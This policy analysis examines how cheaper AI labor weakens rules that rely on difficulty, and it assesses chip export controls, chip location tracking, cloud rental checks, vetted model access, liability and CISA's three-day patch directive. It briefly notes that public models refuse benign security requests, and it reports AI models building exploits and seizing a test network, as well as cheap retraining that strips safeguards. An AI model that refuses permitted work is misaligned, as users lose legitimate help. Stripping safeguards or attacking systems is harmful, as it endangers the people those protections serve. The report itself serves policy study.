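Even if the pace did double, agents may not have acquired research judgment. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits the speed of the whole. If agents did half the researchers' work almost instantly and contributed nothing to the other half, research would go twice as fast. AISI's *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI fits this explanation. It says agents write code and run experiments, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

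Research judgment therefore belongs in the last group for now. But a rule that depends on researchers being scarce could weaken well before agents acquire that judgment, because each researcher could direct more work. Research judgment's place in the last group also needs frequent review, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

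There is less disagreement about physical work. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will probably advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. It adds that this will give people a strong incentive, and more money, to remove the physical bottlenecks. On chips, Epoch AI expects Huawei's systems to improve substantially by 2030, but thinks export controls constrain the most important ways Huawei could scale up.

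### How quickly the cost falls

The order doesn't show how long each difficulty will last. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI how quickly the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. Over three years, it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

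If that rate applied, a task that costs $2,000 today, about what each Windows exploit cost with Mythos Preview, would cost about $154 ($2,000 ÷ 13) after one year and about $12 after two.

The projection depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a performance level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. After one year, the $2,000 task would cost $27 at the faster rate and $426 at the slower one. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

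Other studies disagree about the trend:

- *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* estimates that the cost of a given score on one coding benchmark halves every 1.0 to 2.4 months, depending on the statistical method. Even the slowest of these rates is a 31-fold fall each year, which would bring the $2,000 task down to about $65.
- Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell by only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all during the last six months. At that rate the task would still cost about $1,200 after a year.

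Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers listed prices across the whole market. Zhu also examined the price of completing a task and couldn't establish that it had fallen, but the data were too limited to test Epoch AI's result. The cheapest route is usually more relevant than the average price for a rule that has to stop determined people.

A more serious weakness of the projection is that none of the five benchmarks resembles a long job with incomplete files and an active opponent. A cheap model can match an older one on exam questions but be unable to build an exploit that the older one could. The actor then has to keep paying for a leading model, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning.

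The cost of human checking also limits how far the total can fall. If the $2,000 task needs another $1,000 of checking, a 13-fold fall in computing costs would reduce the total from $3,000 to $1,154 after one year, and further falls could not bring it below $1,000. An attacker who can see that an exploit works spends almost nothing on checking, so the $154 figure is more plausible for an exploit than for a bank's new payments program.

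### When cheaper work changes behavior

When something becomes easier to develop, people don't necessarily do more of it right away, and attacks on computers show how much ease and use can differ. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 177 reported attacks involving AI between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI ran at least part of the attack in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 in 2025. The database counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

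Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. A poll like this could easily miss a rise in attacks on companies, but it is good evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on the public. Defenders' behavior changed faster. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 serious flaws that major organizations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

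Work can also become cheaper without institutions producing better results. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue, for example, that legal help could stay expensive even if AI does the drafting, because of licensing rules, opponents with the same tools, and the time that judges and lawyers need.

Curl and colleagues' best evidence is the history of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search and copy, but there were also far more of them, and lawyers used the extra volume to burden their opponents. If AI cuts the cost of preparing a document by 90 percent and both sides respond by preparing ten times as many, each side spends the same as before but the judge has ten times as much to read.

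Many organizations face similar obstacles. A bank that could use an agent to translate its accounts program in a week might still keep its old supplier for another year while it completes audits, approvals and staff training.

Attackers and small teams face far fewer of these obstacles. A criminal doesn't need a license or an auditor's approval, and chardet's maintainer could release a rewrite after five days because hardly anyone had to agree. Attackers and defenders have the same tools, as both sides in a lawsuit do, but a hospital that uses AI to find a flaw must also test the fix and schedule an update, while an attacker can start at once. Slow institutions delay the benefits of easier work more than they delay attacks, so their slowness is a poor reason to keep a long patch deadline.

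An AI company that limits access to its newest model can delay a small team only until an open model can do the same job, which may not be long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several general measures. The gap could be longer for difficult work such as building exploits, and a small machine can run only a few agents at once.

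## Replacing difficulty with controls on chips and model access

When agents remove the difficulty that a rule depends on, the outcome its makers feared may still be worth preventing. A government or company then needs a substitute control that works without that difficulty.

A substitute that depends on the same kind of difficulty will fail in the same way. Making software patches harder to interpret, for example, would do little to slow exploits, because agents are already good at working out what a patch changed. A substitute should therefore depend on something that agents can't easily produce, such as manufactured chips, physical materials, legal responsibility, or control of a service that users can't run for themselves. Identity qualifies only if somebody verifies it against records that the applicant doesn't control, because an agent can easily write a convincing application.

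| Substitute lever | What it can stop | Main cost | Who operates it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | A restricted country getting enough chips for large-scale AI | Lost sales | Governments of countries that design or make chips | Smuggling, or a rival supply |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | The growth of that rival supply | Lost sales for allies' companies | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan | An ally refuses, or the buyer develops its own machines |
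| Location checks | Chips moving unnoticed after their sale | Servers, inspections and new security risks | Chipmakers and governments | Old chips can't report, or someone tampers with the system |
| Cloud-customer checks | Restricted companies renting chips | Paperwork and slower sales | Cloud companies | No provider sees a customer's whole use |
| Vetted model access | Public use of a dangerous ability | Legitimate users go without | AI companies | An open-weight model catches up |
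| Liability | Carelessness by companies that can pay | Lawsuits and insurance | Courts | The person responsible is unknown, abroad or broke |
| Supplier screening | Purchases of dangerous materials | Delays and staff time | Suppliers | Some suppliers don't take part |

### Limits on chips and the machines that make them

Agents can help a company leave CUDA, but they can't manufacture chips, so a limit on chip sales passes the test easily. It still works only as well as the government enforces it, and US policy has changed direction several times. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, loosened the limit. It had previously presumed it would refuse licenses to sell certain chips to China, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it considers each application on its merits. This made it easier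 to get a license for Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than its Blackwell chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales give China high-end chips it wouldn't otherwise have, which improves its ability to develop leading models.

Congress is now moving the other way with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The ban might cost Nvidia little at first, because the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped its licensed H200 sales there. The House included this bill and two other export-control bills in its final version of the annual defense bill, according to The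 Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). As of December 9, Congress had not passed the package but was on track to do so within days.

Another of the three, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have 150 days to align their export rules with American ones. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

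Allies bear much of the cost of limiting equipment sales. Faisal reports that ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. A government that loses tax revenue and jobs to another country's policy may enforce it halfheartedly. The limit depends on all three countries enforcing it, because a buyer needs only one willing seller.

The other common objection is that the controls encourage China to build its own chip supply. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead, which helps pay for Huawei's next chip. These extra customers increase Huawei's output if it is limited by demand, but not if it is limited by chipmaking equipment. The objection is therefore a better argument against controlling chips alone than against controlling chips and equipment together. It gets stronger over time, since years of guaranteed customers also reward Chinese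 companies for developing the equipment.

### Finding chips after their sale

Limiting sales doesn't show regulators where a chip goes after it is sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. Estimates like this are uncertain because they extrapolate from the smuggling that investigators know about. For example, 100,000 known smuggled chips would mean a total of 200,000 if investigators had missed half, or 1 million if they had missed 90 percent.

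The third bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to check where exported chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections, statements by the company, or signals from the chip.

Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He and two colleagues judged five kinds of location check by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signals with measured travel times met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software all fell short on security.

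The signal method estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the message was sent, the chip is at most 100 kilometers from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building it is in or who is using it.

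Feldgoise and his colleagues also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals did. The result depends on assumptions about smuggling, but it held across a wide range of them. The researchers recommend using inspections only to follow up on suspicious cases.

There is now less dispute over whether chipmakers can build such a system. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on November 30 it announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify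 their chips' location. The software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement.

The 100,000 figure shows that the software works at scale, but it's weak evidence that the software catches smugglers. The figure is less than a quarter of the estimated number of chips smuggled in two years, and customers who chose to install a tracking tool are probably not the ones diverting chips.

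The check is harder to apply to chips already in circulation. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, summarizes the options in CSET's report. Building the check into the hardware is the most secure option, but it can't cover chips that customers already have. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. CSET recommends firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, as a compromise. A firmware update can reach many existing chips, but somebody has to install it, and anyone holding a smuggled chip has good reason not to. The check would therefore work best on future sales, where a missing reply from a registered chip would be a reason to investigate.

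R Street Institute objects mainly on security grounds. The system would add an outside connection to a protected part of the chip that currently keeps a customer's data safe even from the computer's operator. It would also need between 39 and 500 servers around the world, each a target for attack. Whether the connection would defeat the purpose of the protected part depends on how engineers design it, so R Street Institute goes too far in concluding that it would. But the concern is more serious now that AI models do original security research. A tracking system is software, so it is protected partly by the skill needed to break it, and that skill is becoming easier to obtain. A location check passes the test for substitutes only if its makers can find and fix flaws faster than others exploit them, or if physical inspections back it up.

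### Checking what a chip is doing

A chip's location doesn't show whether it is training an AI model or forecasting the weather. Hardware attestation provides some of that information. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the customer's data. Fleet Intelligence already uses cryptography to verify that chips are intact, but not every chip under export control has the hardware needed for attestation. Knowing which software is running also doesn't reveal the user's purpose.

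Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Those that would help with cloud services are the most advanced:

| Mechanism | What it establishes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Available now |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Available now if providers cooperate |
| Electricity monitoring | Where large computing sites are | Available now as a rough check |
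| Customer identity checks | Who is renting chips, and for what stated purpose | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| Metering on the chip | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research and development |

Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but many of their flags can still be false alarms when few jobs are AI training. If a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 500 are AI training, a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds will correctly flag 475 training jobs and wrongly flag 475 others, so half of its flags will be wrong. A provider could use those flags to choose which customers to ask for more information, but they are too unreliable to justify punishing anyone. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who are trying to hide what they do.

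Metering on the chip would give the strongest evidence. In one design, each chip has 10,000 small circuits that count down the computing a license allows. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, or 0.5 percent. The main obstacles are designing the meter, making it resist tampering and persuading governments to trust it. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have it. On that estimate, if chipmakers started now, widespread metering would arrive between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

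The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are therefore the least developed. They also depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the mechanisms are ready. Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, which is the standard international nuclear inspectors use, instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with. A government could then detect cheating by another state even if that state could open the chip.

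### Checking who rents a chip

A company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology says cloud access is the easiest route for restricted companies. This fits Zvi Mowshowitz's advice to watch how difficult each option is compared with the others.

For years it was unclear whether BIS could legally restrict such rentals, because US export law was written for goods, not online services. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the Senate's version of the bill defines cloud services too narrowly.

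BIS (2026) announced a new rule in November, before the Senate had acted, and said it aimed to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

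The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a leading model quickly, but enough to serve many customers or run many agents. The rule therefore restricts large-scale training much more than inference. It also counts data centers that operate as one system together toward the threshold.

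Cloud providers can check a company's identity, its owners and how much computing it rents. They can do much of this without reading anyone's data, since they already count chip-hours for billing. Each provider sees only its own customers, though, and nobody routinely combines the records. A 2023 US executive order made American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities, but President Trump revoked it in 2025.

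The controls burden honest customers too. The November rule also requires licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-owned buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supports the aim but worries about "vilifying an entire region". A delay of the same length also hurts small buyers more than large ones, which can employ lawyers and order a year ahead.

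### Vetted access to AI models

An AI company can decide who uses a model through its service and what they may do with it. It can release the model in stages, check who users are and why they need access, and monitor their requests for signs of misuse. These measures work only while the model stays on computers that the company controls.

The main example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that by early June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws and that Anthropic was admitting more organizations.

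Anthropic also had a separate scheme for security professionals, which it expanded into three tiers of access in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the models available to everyone block most cybersecurity work, while approved users face fewer blocks, and that each tier includes Claude Mythos 5.1. In return, users accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). This monitoring is uncomfortable for a security firm because its requests may reveal flaws in a client's systems. OpenAI announced a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Managed access to biological AI tools follows the same principle.

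Blocking most cybersecurity work inconveniences people with no wish to attack anyone. A programmer who asks a public model to check a login page for flaws may get a refusal because an attacker could make the same request. Anthropic acknowledges it is still trying to reduce such mistakes. Vetting helps because it replaces a guess about the request with information about the person making it, but somebody has to process each application. Large companies with a security department will usually qualify more easily than a hospital's only IT employee.

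Vetting can also fail if an approved user misuses the model or loses control of an account. Monitoring reduces that risk but can't remove it. Theft of the model would be much worse, because the company couldn't monitor or block use of the stolen copy.

### How long a head start lasts

Restricting access to a model delays the spread of its abilities. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to the AISI estimate reported by The Decoder. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. The estimate doesn't cover that model's jump in ability, so the real gap may be longer. Either way, plans that rely on restricted access should assume a delay of months.

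Other companies can shorten the time for which restricting a model protects people by releasing similarly capable models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated network in every run with its safeguards off, and it is available to the public with its safeguards on. Against attackers who could use either company's model, the restriction on Mythos models now protects people only as well as OpenAI's safeguards do.

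The benefit of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. By November 2, about seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers of open-source software had released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If they released all of those fixes after April, they averaged about 90 a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 would take about four years. The rate may well rise, and the figures exclude the partners' fixes to their own products, but seven months is clearly too short a head start for volunteers working at this pace. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Funding maintainers might now do more good than restricting access for another month.

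While a restriction lasts, it excludes defenders as well as attackers. Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to confirm it had joined, in June, two months after the project started. Others may have joined without announcing it. It makes sense to choose the makers of the most important software first, because one fix from them protects millions of users. However, their customers benefit only after installing the updates, and organizations that wrote their own software get no such help. Anthropic has since started a program that sends engineers and models to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes wider access for security professionals as another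 step in the same direction.

When a company restricts a model's release, it should list what defenders need to finish during the delay and widen access as they finish it. Otherwise the delay leaves most defenders no better prepared than before.

### The case against restricting open models

If open-weight models end a head start, a government might want to restrict them too. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that this could reduce safety because some people who lose legal access will switch to unauthorized copies or foreign services, where regulators see less. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is especially concerned about countries that can't train their own models. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. For many of the rest, a downloaded model is the only alternative to sending their data abroad.

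Gomes also doubts that any one government could contain open models. DeepSeek developed its R1 model under US export controls and released it in January 2025. An American ban on releasing open models wouldn't have applied to DeepSeek, and once people have downloaded a model, no government can recall every copy.

Restricting open models would also not fix a related weakness in closed ones. People can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, at very little cost. Researchers have demonstrated this on an open model and on a closed one whose developer let customers retrain it. Gomes concludes that governments should regulate the hardware that models run on, for example by limiting how much computing a chip can do without attestation.

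Gomes accepts that the openness that gives countries independence also lets anyone remove a model's safeguards and use it without supervision, and the reply starts from there. After release, the developer of a closed model can still block a misuser, fix a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model can do none of these. Because an open release can't be undone, delaying a model with a new and dangerous ability by a few months gives up much less than a permanent ban would and keeps more options available.

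Gomes's evidence for displacement is also indirect. It includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that some people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the benefit. If a restriction stopped 80 of 100 potential misusers and pushed the other 20 to where regulators could not see them, the public would be less safe only if those 20 did more harm than all 100 would have done in regulators' view.

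The proposal's biggest difficulty is timing, because metering on chips is years from wide use and older chips without it can already run open models. Until the hardware is ready, governments have to choose between imperfect restrictions and almost no control. Gomes also describes, but doesn't argue for, a middle course in which governments combine restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidized access. That answers much of the complaint about exclusion and doesn't require new chips.

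US policy currently places few restrictions on models. The November rule formally removed most of a January 2025 regulation that BIS had already said it wouldn't enforce, including a category that would have controlled exports of some models' weights. For now, developers decide whether to release a model openly, and a reasonable standard is to compare it with the models already available. Withholding a model prevents little if an equally capable open one exists. Otherwise, the developer should test what people could do with the model without its safeguards, because some users will remove them.

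### Liability and suppliers

Liability makes someone pay for harm after it happens, but an agent can't pay. Liability works best when a company would otherwise skip checking an agent's work because other people bear most of the harm, a problem that Catalini and colleagues identified.

Suppose checking a program costs $2,000, and an unchecked one has a 10 percent chance of causing $50,000 of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5,000, so checking is worthwhile for society. A company that never pays for the damage saves $2,000 by skipping the check. If courts always make it pay, skipping the check costs it $5,000 on average. But if only one victim in five wins a claim, the expected payment falls to $1,000 and the company will skip the check. How well liability works therefore depends on how easily victims can trace the harm and prove its cause. Laws that make companies keep records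 of what their agents did would help victims do both.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, can make companies liable for harm caused by the modified AI models they deploy. Gomes notes a gap in the EU's separate rules for general-purpose AI. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the retraining that removes safeguards is usually too small to count. Liability also does little to deter criminals who expect to stay anonymous or have no money, so it can supplement limits on access to dangerous abilities but can't replace them.

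Some harmful projects need a physical product as well as information, and the companies that sell it can refuse orders. An agent might design a biological experiment and fill in the order form, but a supplier still has to make and ship the DNA. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, voluntarily screen customers and the DNA sequences they order. Screening customers matters more as AI improves, because a supplier that doesn't recognize a dangerous design can still ask whether a real laboratory ordered it for a plausible purpose.

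Screening would protect more if the law required it of every supplier. A company that screens voluntarily spends money on staff and loses impatient customers, while a competitor that doesn't screen avoids both. Suppliers would also need a quick way to approve legitimate newcomers. Otherwise a small university laboratory could wait weeks for an order that a well-known institute receives in days.

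## Rewriting deadlines and setting review triggers

If the weakened rule is a deadline, a government can shorten it without replacing the rule. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did this on June 10, 2026, when it issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, a compulsory order on how quickly civilian federal agencies must fix security flaws in their systems. CISA gave AI as one reason, writing in *BOD 26-04* (2026) that attackers' use of it "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out.

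### What the directive replaced

The new directive revoked two older ones. One, from 2019, covered serious flaws in systems connected to the internet. The other, CISA's *BOD 22-01* from 2021, created the agency's catalog of flaws that attackers have already exploited. *BOD 22-01* gave agencies two weeks to fix a cataloged flaw, or six months if the flaw's official identifier dated from before 2021. CISA could also set shorter deadlines, and the security company runZero says it occasionally allowed only one or three days.

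Someone had already exploited every flaw in the catalog, so the two-week deadline can't have relied on exploits being hard to build. CISA noted at the time that attackers used 42 percent of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure. Two weeks was probably tolerable because attackers had too little labor to attack every vulnerable agency at once. AI agents weaken that limit by letting one group run many attacks in parallel. The difficulty of building an exploit mattered more for flaws outside the catalog, many of which agencies could leave unfixed for longer.

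### Four questions about each flaw

An agency now finds its deadline by answering four questions:

1. Can outsiders reach the affected system over the internet?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws?
3. Can an attacker reliably automate every step of an attack, from finding a target to exploiting it?
4. Would an exploit give the attacker total control, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three, so the agency has to work out only the first. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadlines for all 16 combinations:

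| Flaw and system | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited, on the internet | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |
| Exploited, internal | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Not exploited, on the internet | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exploited, internal | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

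"Check" means the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. If total control counts as a "yes", any flaw with three or more yeses has a three-day deadline.

The deadlines run in calendar days. According to the full text in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the count starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalog or when the agency records it on one of its systems, whichever comes first. Cybersecurity Dive reports that agencies had until August 9 to update their procedures and until December 7 to start meeting the deadlines.

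### Two fictional flaws

Suppose an agency's public website for benefit applications has a newly disclosed flaw. Nobody has exploited it yet, but an attacker could automate the whole attack and take total control of the site. The agency has three days to fix it. On the second day the patch isn't ready, so the agency takes the site offline, and the deadline moves to 60 days. Three weeks later CISA adds the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. The deadline returns to three days, and the agency must also check for intruders, even though the site is still offline.

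It isn't clear when those last three days begin. Under a literal reading of the directive, they began when the agency first recorded the flaw, so the agency would already be weeks late. CISA's separate guidance counts its steps from the date a flaw enters the catalog, and it makes more sense to read the directive the same way.

The second flaw lets someone who already has an account on an internal computer take total control of it. Nobody has exploited it, and an attacker can't automate the whole attack because it starts with getting into the network. The agency can wait until the computer's next scheduled major upgrade to fix the flaw. If attackers start using the flaw and CISA catalogs it, the agency has 14 days to fix it. If CISA also decides that attackers can automate the attack, the agency has three days and must check for intruders.

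### Which flaws can wait

The second flaw resembles the Windows flaws in Anthropic's study, several of which Claude Mythos Preview fully exploited. CISA wrote in 2021 that attackers combine flaws, using one to get into a network and another to gain more control. The part of the directive that lets agencies wait therefore relies most on attackers lacking skill. The risk is smaller for Windows because Microsoft bundles its fixes, so an agency that installs a bundle for one urgent flaw also fixes the others. Fixes for specialized programs often aren't bundled.

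Even so, there is a good case for ranking flaws. CISA studied one agency and found that only 1 percent of its flaws needed fixing within three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. At that rate, an agency that had 10,000 flaws and could fix 100 a day could fix the 100 urgent ones in a day. If it worked in random order, some of the urgent flaws would remain until near the end of the 100 days needed to fix them all. Ranking also becomes more useful as AI finds more flaws.

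The ranking depends on up-to-date answers about whether attackers can automate an exploit. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that certifies cloud services, tells providers to assume that attackers can unless there is evidence that they can't. For an unexploited flaw that gives total control of an internet-facing system, that assumption cuts the deadline from 14 days to three. FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules mandatory in June 2027 but moved the date up to December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027.

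FedRAMP's assumption is sensible because a human specialist's idea of what attackers can automate may be out of date. But it puts more flaws in the urgent group. If that group grew from 1 to 20 percent of all flaws, the agency with 10,000 flaws would have 2,000 to fix in three days but could fix only 300.

### What a shorter deadline can't provide

Many agencies have small security teams and incomplete lists of their own equipment. Cybersecurity Dive notes that some will also struggle with the check for intruders. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes CISA's suggested schedule, in which staff define the scope of the problem within two hours, collect evidence and install critical patches within 24, analyze the evidence within 48 and finish a report within 72.

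Keeping two people on duty for all 72 hours would take 18 eight-hour shifts. Five people working one shift a day could cover only 15. If CISA catalogs a flaw on a Friday evening, most of the 72 hours fall on the weekend.

Former officials disagree about tight deadlines for fixing security flaws. ExecutiveGov reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's response to such flaws, says agencies did better with slightly longer deadlines, because very short ones can overwhelm staff and make them worse at setting priorities. Hemant Baidwan, a former security chief at the Department of Homeland Security, accepts that short deadlines are difficult but thinks the traditional pace is no longer sustainable. Both could be right, since attackers can get faster even if agencies have no more staff.

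Recent results suggest that many organizations can't meet even the old deadlines. The security company Tenable cites a Verizon report which found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of cataloged flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, adds that the median time to install a patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon's data include many organizations outside CISA's authority, so federal agencies may be faster. But SecurityWeek notes that the old directive required agencies to report their progress and didn't penalize those that missed a deadline.

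A safe update may not be ready within three days either. Software makers sometimes need longer to write one, and an old system may stop working after the update is installed. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that agencies can instead disable a system or disconnect it from the internet. That blocks outside attackers, but it also cuts off the people who use the service. An agency that must keep the service running needs a backup system or a way to isolate part of the network, and has to pay for it before an emergency.

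CISA's Chris Butera said agencies should be able to meet the three-day deadline, and that CISA would help those that struggle. CISA had already set a similarly short deadline before December. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that order on Tuesday, October 27. It covered PHP, software behind many websites. CISA also wants other organizations to adopt its approach, and TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* quotes a Forrester analyst who expects deadlines to shorten more widely. A small hospital that copies the three-day deadline will face the same problems without CISA's help.

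### Is three days short enough?

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, so an agency that takes three days can still be too late. The new deadline helps more against slower attackers. This table assumes that the agency learns of the flaw on the day the patch comes out and uses all the time it has:

| Time the attacker needs | Days exposed with a 14-day deadline | Days exposed with a 3-day deadline |
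|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 days | 9 | 0 |
| 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The shorter deadline removes about four-fifths of the exposure to the fastest attacker. Unless CISA has already cataloged the flaw, an agency that first records it five days after the patch comes out has until day eight, so faster scanning could help as much as a shorter deadline.

The directive requires CISA to use data to reassess the deadlines every year, and to keep studying whether new technology justifies shortening them further. That is better than leaving a deadline unchanged until someone complains. But AI models went from beating AISI's small test network to taking over its hardened one in about eight months, so a year is a long time between reviews. The annual review should also consider whether some deadlines could be longer, for example where better isolation has made a kind of flaw less dangerous.

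### Other legal clocks

Laws on AI incidents set deadlines for reporting harm rather than for preventing it. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

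Only California's 24-hour rule clearly depends on how soon harm could follow. The 15-day period seems to give a developer time to find out what happened. New York's 72-hour deadline is a compromise between the two and may partly follow custom, since European law already gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data.

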